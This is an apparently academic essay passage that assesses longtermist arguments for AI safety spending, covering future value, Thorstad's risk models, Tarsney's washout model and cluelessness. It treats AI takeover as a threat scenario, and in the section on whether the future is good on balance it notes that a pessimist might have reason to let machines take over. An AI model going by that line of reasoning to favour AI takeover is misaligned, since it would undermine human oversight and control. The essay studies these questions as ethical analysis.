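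The reply works well for tyranny, because a human ruler may well want human subjects. It is weaker for takeover by AI. Greaves and MacAskill accept that a ruling AI's workforce might consist almost entirely of AI systems, and say there are reasons to think these would have moral status. Those reasons suggest that computers could be conscious, but not that the machines a ruling AI builds would be. The AI would presumably choose whatever designs did the work with the fewest resources, and if consciousness used energy without improving the work, the AI would have no reason to include it. The galaxy might then be full of factories and probes but contain nobody whose life could go well or badly, which a person-affecting theorist would consider no worse than extinction.

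If the future is large enough, the reply can hold even with a lot of doubt about consciousness. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a takeover would lead to a conscious population as large as the one we would otherwise have. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of a trillion lives per $100 then falls to 100 billion, and somewhat further if the workers' lives are only a little worse than ours would have been.

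The restricted estimate, by contrast, excludes digital minds, so its 10¹⁴ lives include no conscious AI workers. On this estimate, $100 saves 100 lives. If the threat is an AI takeover that would wipe out humanity, most of those lives belong to humans who would otherwise never exist, and a person-affecting critic doesn't count such lives. For this kind of takeover, Greaves and MacAskill therefore can't answer the critic without including digital minds.

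### Is the future good on balance?

A total utilitarian has reason to want a large future only if the average life in it is worth living. Beckstead thought it probably would be, but called this an open question. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, argues that longtermists have mostly taken for granted that it would be. Anthis co-founded the Sentience Institute, which researches moral concern for animals and digital minds.

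He worries most about beings that can suffer but cannot protect themselves. Today these include animals on factory farms and in the wild, and in a settled galaxy they might include countless small digital minds. People could create these minds for labor, scientific experiments, or entertainment such as war games. Someone might threaten to torture simulated copies of a rival unless the rival handed over resources, and then carry out the threat. Evolution may also produce more suffering than happiness. If competition shapes future minds as it shaped those of wild animals, it may favor traits that spread well even when they cause suffering.

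On the other side, people want good lives for themselves and often for others, and technology helps them get what they want. People have also reduced violence, disease and poverty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, are among those who conclude that preventing extinction does more good than harm. Anthis says their case relies heavily on human intentions. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* responds by raising uncertainties about their thesis.

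Factory farming shows how hard this is to settle. Almost nobody wants animals to suffer, so the suffering may end once technology offers another way to get cheap meat. But people could end it now and choose not to, which suggests that people can mean well towards some beings and still treat others terribly.

Anthis scores each argument and combines the scores by several methods, using other people's estimates as well as his own. Roughly three in ten of the totals are strongly negative, four in ten are slightly negative, three in ten are slightly positive, and almost none are strongly positive. These proportions describe how often the different methods give each answer, not how likely the future is to be bad. His own scores are intuitions, and he advises taking all such estimates with "golf balls of salt".

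If future lives were worth only a tenth of what longtermists assume, AI safety would still beat bednets by 400 to one on the restricted estimate. A future that is bad on balance would reverse the comparison, and this doesn't require a high probability of disaster. If a terrible future is 100 times as bad as a good one is good, a 1% chance of the terrible future outweighs a 99% chance of the good one. Much therefore depends on how the worst possible suffering compares with the greatest possible happiness. Anthis says that when we imagine the two extremes, the suffering tends to seem larger.

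A common reply is that humanity should survive first and decide later whether to expand. Anthis thinks this is circular, since the worry was that our descendants would choose badly. They also could not easily reverse expansion once self-copying probes were on their way to other stars. He would rather shift some effort from preventing extinction to improving the quality of future lives, which includes some kinds of AI safety work.

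Greaves and MacAskill similarly argue that even if the future is bad on balance, work on AI can make it less bad, because a long-lasting civilization will exist either way. But this argument also assumes that the civilization after a takeover is conscious. If human expansion would produce more suffering than happiness, a galaxy of unfeeling machines would be better, and a pessimist would have reason, for the far future's sake, to let the machines take over. Anyone who wants to prevent every kind of AI takeover for the sake of the far future has to believe that the human alternative would be good.

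### From high stakes to duty

Greaves and MacAskill's principle is that high stakes create a duty, unless fulfilling it would break a serious moral rule or require a large personal sacrifice. They support it by pointing out that most people reject Kant's view that one should not lie even to save a friend's life, and do so because the stakes are so high. They add that in wartime people may have to give up luxuries, live apart from their families and risk their lives. *In defense of stakes sensitivity*, written in reply to the philosopher Charlotte Unruh, calls the principle extremely modest because it doesn't go as far as many people who aren't utilitarians, who think that high enough stakes can override even the most serious moral rules.

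One objection is that good outcomes don't create duties when nobody in particular would be worse off without them. *Staking Our Future*, by Mogensen, examines the longtermist argument in light of the non-identity problem. Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to fight climate change, although most of the expected damage will fall on people who aren't yet born and whose identities depend on the policy. This example gives good support for a duty to improve the lives of whoever comes later, but it doesn't show that we have a duty to make sure anyone does. It therefore supports work against tyranny more than work against extinction.

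*If Contractualism, Then AMF* asks what we could say to a desperately poor person whose child may die because we moved money from the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, to reducing existential risk. Contractualists think we must be able to justify our choices to each person they affect, and many of them don't allow tiny claims from different people to be added together. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety improves each future person's prospects by one chance in 100,000. The child's risk of dying from malaria is probably far higher. If we compare claims one at a time, the child's is stronger, however many future people there are.

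Rights and special obligations limit the duty even for people who let small claims add up. Greaves and MacAskill allow that torture may always be wrong and that a parent may always be permitted to save her own child. They also deny that the argument would excuse atrocities. But many obligations are more ordinary, such as a health minister's duties to the patients who rely on her, or a country's duty to compensate people it has injured. The principle is less modest than its defenders say unless these count as serious constraints, and if they do, it doesn't apply and we need another argument for putting the far future first.

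Greaves and MacAskill are more confident about where a donor should send money already set aside for charity than about how much she should give, or how much a government should spend on the far future rather than on its own citizens. They argue that rich societies now do so little for the far future that they must be well below any plausible limit on what morality can demand. This argument supports doing more, but a government could do much more and still spend most of its budget on the people it already has obligations to.

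## Whether high risk lowers the value of preventing extinction

Advocates of work on preventing extinction usually argue that the risk is high. In 2020 Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Thorstad argues that high estimates like these can undermine the longtermist case. If the risk stays high, humanity will probably die out before long even if we prevent a catastrophe this century, so preventing one gains only a little more time.

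*High risk, low reward* accepts expected value and allows for total utilitarianism, so longtermists can't answer it just by defending their ethics. It challenges the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomical value. The paper uses "pessimist" to mean someone who thinks existential risk is very high, at about 20% per century.

### Why the level of risk drops out

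Thorstad starts with a simple model that he takes from Ord. Each century that humanity survives is worth a fixed amount v. Each century also carries the same risk r of extinction, after which there is no more value. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth nearly a thousand.

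Now suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and later risks stay the same. Our chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. If we do survive it, humanity can expect 1/r centuries, counting this one. The gain is therefore

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

If the risk of extinction is 20% every century, halving this century's risk adds ten percentage points to our chance of surviving it. Survivors can expect five centuries, so we gain half a century on average. The gain is the same if the risk is 2%, because halving it adds only one point but survivors can expect 50 centuries. A higher risk doesn't change the value of halving it, because it gives us more to prevent but shortens the future in the same proportion. Removing all of this century's risk would add only one century.

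The same reasoning applies to AI takeover. If the chance of a takeover were 10% in every century, preventing one now would delay takeover by about ten centuries on average.

Greaves and MacAskill's comparison with bednets uses absolute cuts in risk, measured in percentage points. On the simple model, an absolute cut of d is worth d × v/r, so it is worth a hundred times less if r is 20% than if r is 0.2%. They assumed that spending $100 on AI safety reduces the risk by 10⁻¹². With 10 billion lives per century and r at 20%, that saves 0.05 lives. This is still twice as many as $100 spent on bednets saves, but 2,000 times fewer than the 100 lives in their restricted estimate.

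Cutting the risk in every future century by a fraction f adds f/(1 − f) × v/r, where v is the value of one century and r is the risk per century. If r is 20%, a permanent 10% cut is worth only five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. An astronomical gain would require removing almost all risk permanently, and Thorstad doubts that any institution we create today could do that for millions of years.

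### If later centuries are worth more

A longtermist will object that later centuries could be worth far more than this one. Thorstad therefore lets the value of the Nth century from now be N, N² or N³ times v. Cubic growth is roughly what we would get if settlers spread in every direction at a constant speed, because the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. A cut of f is worth fv/r under linear growth and fv(2 − r)/r² under quadratic growth. For a 10% cut, the results in multiples of v are:

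| Growth in value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% | r = 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth makes survival more valuable at every level of risk, but much more so when risk is low. Under quadratic growth, someone who puts r at 0.2% should value the same 10% cut in risk about 11,000 times as much as someone who puts it at 20%.

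Constant risk works like a discount rate, because the later a benefit comes, the less likely we are to survive to enjoy it. A risk of 20% per century is equivalent to discounting at about 0.22% a year. Thorstad points out that critics of longtermism could use this in place of pure time preference, which most philosophers reject. At that level of risk, the chance of lasting 100,000 years, about as long as light takes to cross the Milky Way, is one in 10⁹⁷, so a galaxy-scale future adds almost nothing to the expected value of preventing extinction.

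Settling the Solar System quickly could make reducing risk very valuable, even if risk stays high. On Newberry's figures, the Solar System could hold a billion times as many people as Earth. If the risk were 20% in every century and people filled the Solar System in 500 years, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 33 million centuries like ours. If filling it took 10,000 years, the extra people would add only about 0.02 centuries to the value of the cut. Thorstad recognizes that the timing matters, and he doubts that people will expand so aggressively.

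He also rejects endless exponential growth, because income per person growing at 2.1% a year would pass $10¹⁰⁰ within 110 centuries. This is a good objection to endless growth, but the Solar System example needs only a few centuries of very fast growth. His growth models show that a pessimist can't rely on slow expansion to make preventing extinction highly valuable, but they leave open the possibility that a sudden expansion could.

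### The time of perils

The reply that Thorstad takes most seriously is the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if we survive this period. The astronomer Carl Sagan described civilizations that discover how to destroy themselves and then either learn to limit what they do or perish.

Suppose the perilous period lasts N centuries, each with risk r, and the risk is s per century after that. A safe future is then worth V = v(1 − s)/s, and cutting this century's risk by f is worth

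fv[1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + fr(1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹V

The first term covers the perilous period and is never more than fv. In the second term, fr is the added chance of surviving this century, and (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ is the chance of then surviving the other perilous centuries. For a 10% cut with r at 20%, the results are again in multiples of v:

| Later risk per century | N = 2 | N = 5 | N = 10 | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
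| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

With two perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1%, the cut in risk is worth 16 centuries. (The text of Thorstad's draft gives 160, but his formula and table give 16. The value is 160 if the later risk is 0.01%.) To get an astronomical value, the longtermist needs a short perilous period, a very low risk afterwards and probably some growth in value too.

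Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she should put great effort into surviving the weekend. The other faces it for a year, so his chance of surviving is less than one in 10³⁵, and he would do better to enjoy the days he has.

The formula also shows that Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk does not always hold. For a given N, the formula's second term is largest when r equals 1/N. With two perilous centuries, a 10% cut is worth about eight times as much when r is 20% as when it is 2%. High risk therefore strengthens the longtermist's case if the danger will soon pass, but weakens it if the danger will last. The estimates from Ord and the Oxford conference cover only this century, so someone can accept them without expecting the same risk in every later century.

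Thorstad has become more cautious in his criticism of the time of perils hypothesis. He called it "probably false" in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), but in *High risk, low reward* he says only that the arguments he considers for it are inconclusive.

### Wisdom and wealth as ways out

Pessimists think risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will be even more powerful, so they need to explain why risk would fall. Sagan answers that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power, and Ord adopts this view. Ord compares humanity to a young person who may acquire virtues such as patience and unity.

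Thorstad objects that neither writer explains how this would happen or how far it would reduce risk. To test how much unity would help, he supposes that all countries merge into one. China and India each contain over 15% of the world's people, so a merger would multiply the number of people their governments care about by less than seven. Even for a country with 5%, that number would grow only twentyfold, whereas the pessimist needs risk to fall by a factor of 2,000, from 20% to perhaps 0.01%. Governments could try to become more patient by appointing commissioners to represent future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

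The point about patience is convincing, but the one about unity leaves out arms races. Countries build dangerous weapons largely because they fear each other. A single government would have no rival to arm against, so it could reduce risk by much more than a factor of twenty without caring any more about each citizen. But it would bring other dangers, including permanent tyranny.

Thorstad thinks the best of the arguments he examines comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 paper *Existential risk and growth*. Aschenbrenner divides the economy into one sector that makes consumer goods and another that makes people safer. In each sector, output depends on technology and labour:

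C = AᵅL₁ and H = BᵅL₂

Here C is consumption, H is safety output, A and B are the two sectors' levels of technology, and L₁ and L₂ are their workforces. The constant α measures how much technology adds. Existential risk is then proportional to

Cᵋ ÷ Hᵝ

where ε and β measure how strongly consumption raises risk and safety output lowers it. If ε and β are equal, doubling both outputs leaves the risk unchanged, so safety output has to grow faster than consumption for risk to fall.

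Growth can eventually lower risk because rich people gain little from buying more and have more to lose by dying, so they move workers and research into safety. Aschenbrenner proves that if the benefit of extra consumption falls quickly enough, and consumption doesn't raise risk much more strongly than safety output lowers it, the best allocation of resources drives risk towards zero. Risk may rise for several centuries first. Economists call such a rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar pattern in pollution.

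Thorstad's main objection is that pessimists fear technology more than consumption. Buying more clothes, for example, doesn't make engineered pathogens more dangerous. Technology is also an input to both sectors in the model, so we can't assume the proof would still work if technology replaced consumption.

Safety research can be dangerous too. If we learned to deflect asteroids away from Earth, somebody could use the same method to send one towards us, and Ord thinks this danger is greater than the danger of a natural impact. The result also assumes that society allocates its resources in the best way, but a country that pays for safety gets only part of the benefit, so each country has reason to leave the work to others.

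These objections show that wealth alone won't guarantee safety. The mechanism could still work, since rich societies spend more on staying alive, and some safety technologies, such as vaccines, seem much more useful for defence than for attack. Aschenbrenner's own timescale may be a bigger problem, because if risk stays high for several centuries before it falls, much of the value in the table disappears even if the later risk is very low.

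### Whether AI could end the perils

Neither paper answers the reply that AI-focused longtermists most need, which is that AI could end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that can manage existential risks. Thorstad sets this claim aside in a footnote, saying it raises too many difficult questions to settle in one paper. A longtermist who relies on it can therefore accept all his objections to the other arguments.

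In her view, we may face the danger of AI takeover only once. If the first extremely powerful systems do what people want, any later rogue system will have to overcome them despite their head start. But Ord attributes only about ten of his seventeen percentage points of risk to AI. If the rest recurred every century, the risk in each later century would be nearly 7%, and a 10% cut in this century's total risk would be worth a quarter of a century.

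Aligned AI would therefore have to protect us from almost everything else. It might spot a new pathogen early and design a vaccine within days, or enforce a treaty against weapons of mass destruction. If it could also stabilize institutions as Finnveden and colleagues describe, the risk might fall to one in a billion per year, or about 10⁻⁷ per century. If the perils last only for this century and r is 20%, cutting r by a tenth, to 18%, is then worth about 200,000 centuries, before allowing for population growth.

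Very high risk now and very low risk later would be less of a coincidence if one technology explained both. An AI that could defeat every human defence could also, if it were on our side, build much better defences than we can.

This reply still has serious gaps. AI could help attackers as well as defenders, and defenders have to stop every attempt. Powerful AI may also speed up the discovery of new dangers. An authority strong enough to prevent every catastrophe for a million years could be a permanent dictatorship, which is itself an existential catastrophe. Thorstad's models count only extinction, so such a dictatorship would count as a success in them. The longtermist therefore needs AI to make civilization safe and leave it worth preserving.

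### Settlements that fail independently

Sagan thought every civilization would have to settle space to survive. If k settlements each have a chance q of dying out in a century, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out that century is qᵏ. With q at 20%, that chance is 4% for two settlements and about one in ten million for ten.

But some disasters could strike all the settlements at once. If there is a 1% chance of such a disaster each century, the total risk per century can't fall below 1%, however many settlements there are. Thorstad accepts that an asteroid or a supervolcano would almost never destroy two planets at once, but Ord estimates that natural disasters make up only a tiny part of the total risk. Thorstad finds it hard to believe that a superintelligent machine could conquer Earth and then be stopped by a few colonists on Mars, or that people able to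 infect everyone on Earth couldn't get their pathogen onto a spaceship.

This argument is more persuasive for AI than for disease. A journey to Mars takes months, which is long enough for many infections to become apparent, and colonists in sealed habitats could refuse to let anyone in. Only a pathogen that went undetected until it had reached every settlement would be likely to kill everyone, and accidental laboratory releases would rarely involve one.

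Distance between stars would give much better protection. The astronomer Milan Ćirković notes that settlements light years apart might have years to prepare for a catastrophe spreading between them. Thorstad replies that people won't settle many star systems for millennia, which is too late for a pessimist whose argument depends on the perils ending soon. With 20 perilous centuries and a later risk of 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth only 0.4 centuries. Armstrong and Sandberg's self-copying machines could shorten the wait considerably, but AI would probably have to build them, so this protection may also depend on surviving the arrival of AI.

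Settlement may also create risk. Thorstad cites writers who fear that it would lead to war, and weapons can cross interstellar space just as colonists can. Settlement also conflicts with the argument's second premise. Settlements protect each other best if they are independent, but independent settlements are harder to keep on a common course, so a longtermist who relies on them for survival has to be less confident about what the survivors will value.

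### How confident a longtermist must be

Even a small credence in the time of perils can make preventing extinction very valuable. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to the AI scenario, with a later risk of 10⁻⁷ per century, and otherwise expects a 20% risk in every century. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 2,000 centuries. If she gives the scenario a one-in-a-million chance, the same cut is worth only 0.3 centuries.

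Thorstad therefore needs reasons to put the probability of the hypothesis much lower than 1%. Finding the arguments for it inconclusive is not enough, since an inconclusive argument can easily justify 1%. The hypothesis is very specific, because it requires risk to rise sharply, fall by a factor of thousands and then stay low for millions of years. That might be a reason to go lower, but the view that risk has jumped to 20% and will stay there forever is also quite specific.

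General uncertainty about the level of risk is less helpful to the longtermist. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to be nearly certain either way about whether humanity will last a billion years. That is a good reason to expect a long future on average, but on the simple model it doesn't make reducing risk more valuable. Suppose there is a 90% chance that r is always 20% and a 10% chance that it is always 0.01%. The expected future is about 1,000 centuries long, but a 10% cut in this century's risk is still worth a tenth of a century, because it is worth that much in both cases. Higher risk gives us more to prevent but leaves a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel out. The longtermist needs a substantial chance that risk is high now and will be low later.

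The critique also reports that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Nicholas Stern's assumed extinction risk of 0.1% a year is at least ten times too high. On the simple model, a tenfold lower risk makes a fixed absolute cut in risk ten times as valuable, which would help Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, but it doesn't change the value of cutting the risk by a given fraction.

A single constant r can't represent these possibilities well. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends the model to more complicated patterns of risk, effects that last for different lengths of time, and other kinds of growth in value, then tests how sensitive the results are to each assumption. This is better than defending one pattern, but it still requires estimating how probable each pattern is.

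### Three mistakes in the estimates

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published calculations. He argues that longtermists confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all periods, ignore the other risks we face, and assume that people will fill whatever space they have.

His example of the first mistake comes from Bostrom, who in 2013 imagined a billion people living on Earth for a billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. Bostrom inferred that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is worth at least 100 million lives. His inference requires the chance of lasting the full billion years to rise by 10⁻⁸. If risk is constant, even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long requires a risk per century of at most about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ (Thorstad gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁶), which is about 100,000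 times lower than the pessimist's 20%. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives a similar example, in which a one in 100,000 chance of extinction every thousand years leaves humanity only a 0.0045% chance of lasting a billion years.

Thorstad concludes that reducing the total risk is a problem of coordination between generations. If our generation runs a 10% risk and we want an average of one in a million per generation, 100,000 later generations would have to run no risk. We can't monitor them or punish them for being reckless. But if risk is about to fall to a very low level anyway, reducing it now lowers the total by almost as much. In that case Bostrom's calculation works, and his only mistake is not stating such an important assumption.

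To illustrate the second mistake, Thorstad returns to Millett and Snyder-Beattie's $250 billion programme against pandemics. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, 10 billion people would live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% in every century. He first assumes the spending reduces biological risk in every century, then only in this one. The table gives the cost of saving one year of life in each case. For comparison, he puts the cost for the best global health charities at about $100.

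| Chance of biological catastrophe per century | Original estimate | 20% total risk, cut in every century | 20% total risk, cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% to 2% | $0.13 to $0.50 | $50 to $200 | $250 to $1,000 |
| 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $12,500 to $625,000 | $60,000 to $3.1 million |
| 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $7,100 to $20,000 | $35,000 to $100,000 |

(Thorstad prints $5 where the first row has $0.50, but the formula gives $0.50.)

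If we reduce biological risk only in this century, biosecurity is less cost-effective than the charities on every estimate. How much the other risks lower its value again depends on whether they recur. If we faced a 20% risk from them only once, biosecurity would be about a fifth less valuable. Thorstad assumes that they recur in every century, which makes it 2,000 times less valuable.

The third mistake, ignoring population dynamics, doesn't depend on risk. The estimates of future lives are based on how many people a region could support, whereas demographers try to predict how many there will be. The average number of children per woman has fallen from over five in 1965 to about 2.3, and in many countries it is well below the roughly two needed to keep the population steady. The economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world average settles at 1.66, only about 20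 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI safety, $100 would then save about 0.03 future lives, roughly as many lives as $100 spent on bednets would save.

A group that keeps having large families could reverse the population decline. If eight million people increased by 1% a year, they would number eight billion in about 700 years. Thorstad replies that birth rates are falling even in the groups with the most children, and that children don't reliably share their parents' wish for a large family. He also doubts that technology will help, because washing machines and fertility treatment haven't stopped birth rates from falling. He is right that the usual estimates ignore this. Still, Geruso and Spears assume a constant birth rate until humanity has almost vanished, and nobody can be confident about family size a thousand years from now. A 1% chance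 that the population recovers and stays at 10 billion for a million years adds a trillion lives to the expected total, if humanity doesn't go extinct first.

Population growth matters even if settlement is very fast. In the philosopher Christian Tarsney's model, people start settling the stars in a thousand years and spread at a tenth of the speed of light. He finds that reducing extinction risk does more good than global health work if the continuing risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad changes one assumption, so that each colony grows for a thousand years before sending settlers to the next star, about five light years away. This lowers the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

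Digital minds are the largest exception. People might program them to value expansion, and they could then fill the available space even if humans never would. Thorstad notes the uncomfortable consequence that anyone who wants a large digital population may have reason to put its development and safety ahead of the safety and well-being of future humans.

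## Whether anyone can predict effects so far ahead

A longtermist has to know, at least roughly, which acts today will still be doing good thousands or millions of years from now. Critics give three reasons to think nobody can. The effects of an act may fade until the world is as it would have been anyway. They may last, but we may be unable to tell whether they will do good or harm. Or the facts that matter most may be ones nobody has thought of.

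The philosopher G. E. Moore wrote in 1903 that nobody who weighs consequences rationally would rely on a forecast that went beyond a few centuries. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quotes him and adds modern evidence. One study of technology forecasts found that the long-term ones did worse than random guesses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that the accuracy of experts' predictions fell towards chance about five years out, although it stayed significantly above it. Researchers in this field call a forecast long-term if it looks ten years ahead, and Tarsney knows of no collection of forecasts that looks more than a century ahead. The record isn't encouraging, but it covers too short a span to show how well people predict the far future.

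### Effects that fade

The effect of an improvement can end in two ways. If reformers give a country a better constitution, a later government may repeal it. Or the country might have adopted the same constitution 50 years later anyway, in which case the reformers made no difference after that. A few effects do last. Tarsney says that if he buried a corrosion-resistant object deep underground, it would probably still be there in a million years, but this would do nobody any good.

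The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls his version of the objection the washout argument. An improvement, like a political order, may have only a small chance of ending in any given year, but that chance adds up. If the chance is one in 100,000 each year, the improvement has about a one in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years. Its chance of lasting a billion years has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point, and no population estimate is large enough to make up for that.

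But if people settle other stars, there will be far more of them to benefit in the meantime. To find out whether this growth outweighs the fading, Tarsney built the settlement model that Thorstad later modified. Tarsney imagines a foundation with $1 million to spend. It could fund public health in poor countries. He assumes that $3,000 saves a life and that each life saved is worth 30 years of healthy life, so he expects this grant to provide 10,000 such years. Or the foundation could fund work on existential risks such as engineered pandemics. He counts only the benefits of this second grant that come at least a thousand years from now.

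The risk grant raises the chance that an intelligent civilization exists at that point by p. Later events can then cancel the difference. A war or a plague might destroy the civilization that the grant helped to save. Alternatively, another species or aliens might have replaced humanity anyway. If such events happen at a combined rate of r per year, the difference has a chance of e^(−rt) of lasting t years. The expected value of the grant is

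p × ∫ [vₑ + vₛ × n(t)] × e^(−rt) dt

where vₑ is the yearly value of civilization on Earth, vₛ is its yearly value around each settled star, and n(t) is the number of stars that people have settled by year t. In other words, we multiply what is at stake each year by the chance that the grant still matters, add up the years, and multiply the total by p.

Tarsney chooses most of his numbers to be unfavorable to longtermism. He supposes that humanity could raise its chance of surviving the next thousand years by one percentage point if everyone spent that time working only on survival. A million dollars pays ten people for a year, about two trillionths of that work, so p is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. He assumes that Earth stays at six billion years of healthy life per year. He also assumes that settlers leave in a thousand years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light, and that an average star supports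 300 million people, none of them digital.

The table gives the value of the risk grant as a multiple of the value of the public health grant.

| r per year | With settlement | Without settlement | Time until 99% of the value with settlement has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 | 1 million years |
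| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 | 5.6 million years |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 | 1 billion years |

If people settle other star systems, the risk grant does more good as long as the rate of cancelling events is below about 1.3% per century, or one every 7,400 years, by Thorstad's recalculation. The rate for Thorstad's pessimist, who expects a 20% risk of extinction every century, is about 16 times too high. If people never leave the Solar System, and it stays habitable for another 500 million years, the rate has to be below 0.0000012% a year, or one event every 83 million years. Tarsney calls this threshold extremely demanding. Even without other dangers, the chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might exceed it.

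The rate of fading matters so much because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. While settlers are spreading through the Milky Way, a fading rate one-tenth as high makes the grant about 10,000 times as valuable. The table also shows that longtermism can hold even if effects wash out long before a billion years. If r is one in 100,000, nothing we do will matter in a billion years, yet the risk grant still does 33,000 times as much good as public health, nearly all of it within a million years. Tarsney concludes that we may have reason to be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years, but not billions or trillions.

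A larger p would also help the longtermist. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumption that $100 spent on AI safety cuts the risk of catastrophe by 10⁻¹², $1 million cuts it by 10⁻⁸, which is half a million times Tarsney's figure. If the whole gain lasted for the first thousand years, the grant would beat public health spending at any annual rate below 0.6%, even without settlement. Assuming the whole gain lasts that long is generous, because a civilization that avoids an AI catastrophe can still end in some other way. At a risk of 20% per century, only about one in nine would last a thousand years.

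Nobody knows r, so Tarsney also averages over different possibilities. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that people settle the stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that r is no higher than one in a million. The risk grant is then worth at least 47 times as much as public health. Longtermism therefore survives washout fairly easily for anyone willing to act on chances that small.

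The result is less favourable to attempts to improve institutions or moral values. Later generations can undo such improvements more easily than they can undo extinction, and they might have made them without our help. Either possibility raises r. This is a problem for Beckstead's proposal to look beyond existential risk to smaller trajectory changes, unless AI soon makes institutions far more durable than they have been.

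Tarsney thinks ignorance is the main obstacle to improving the far future. He imagines someone who knows the exact probability of every possible outcome of any act. She could write a book of instructions for putting civilization on a better course, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to persuade powerful people to follow it. The rest of us are physically able to type the same book but don't know what to write.

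### Effects that could be good or bad

The model assumes that it is better for a civilization to exist than not. Tarsney considers the possibility that civilizations last but swing unpredictably between good and bad conditions. Saving one might then have a large effect on the far future but an expected value close to zero. He doubts this because the good and bad periods would have to balance almost exactly. His reply is fair if we know which would outweigh the other, but if we don't, we can't use a slight imbalance to decide what to do.

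Philosophers call the general problem cluelessness and distinguish a harmless form from a serious one. Greaves and MacAskill illustrate the harmless form, simple cluelessness, with the choice of whether to go shopping on a given day. If you go, you may delay another customer by a minute, which may change when she conceives a child and therefore who that child is. Over the centuries, the effects could be enormous. But you have no more reason to expect a great benefactor to be born if you go than if you stay home, so the unknown effects cancel out in expectation, and you can decide on ordinary grounds, such as whether you need milk.

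The serious form of the problem, which Greaves calls complex cluelessness, arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of digital minds. The campaign might prevent terrible mistreatment of AI systems and encourage them to cooperate with us. It might also win sympathy for AI systems with dangerous goals and make them harder to control. These effects don't cancel out like those of a shopping trip, because there is a specific argument for each. A new fact about how AI systems behave could strengthen both arguments without helping us judge whether the campaign would do more good than harm.

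Greaves and MacAskill argue that AI safety work is unlike shopping because it has an intended effect. They think it would be too pessimistic to insist that such work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This shows that AI safety isn't a case of simple cluelessness, but an intended effect isn't enough to rule out complex cluelessness, since campaigning for digital minds also has an intended effect and we are still complexly clueless about it.

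Some philosophers think that when evidence is this poor, we should represent our beliefs with many probabilities instead of one. One option is then better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. Greaves and MacAskill reply that no reasonable set of probabilities would include one under which AI safety saves only 0.001 lives per $100, though they are less sure of this than of the corresponding claim about a single best estimate. DiGiovanni thinks they understate how easily an intervention can backfire. If the set includes even one probability under which safety work does harm overall, we can't say by this rule that the work is better than doing nothing.

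### Considerations that nobody has thought of

Greaves and MacAskill ask us to imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages. The scientific and industrial revolutions probably mattered most for their future, but these longtermists would not have thought to hasten them. They might instead have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence. We may be just as far from knowing what matters most for our own future.

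Greaves and MacAskill reply that failing to think of a possibility is like lacking a piece of evidence. We would choose differently if we had it, but we can still choose rationally without it. They also suggest adding a "catchall" to the list of possibilities to stand for everything we haven't thought of. Finally, they point out that even if the best options have never occurred to us, we can still assess the ones that have, which is enough for an argument that needs only a lower limit.

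This may show that the medieval longtermist reasoned well from what he knew, but his reasoning did not help the people he converted by force. The catchall also needs a value, and it is hard to see where we would get one. The most worrying part of the example is that the option he did think of was harmful, which the reply about undiscovered options does not address. If an unknown consideration can turn an apparent benefit into a harm, our current estimates are not a safe lower limit.

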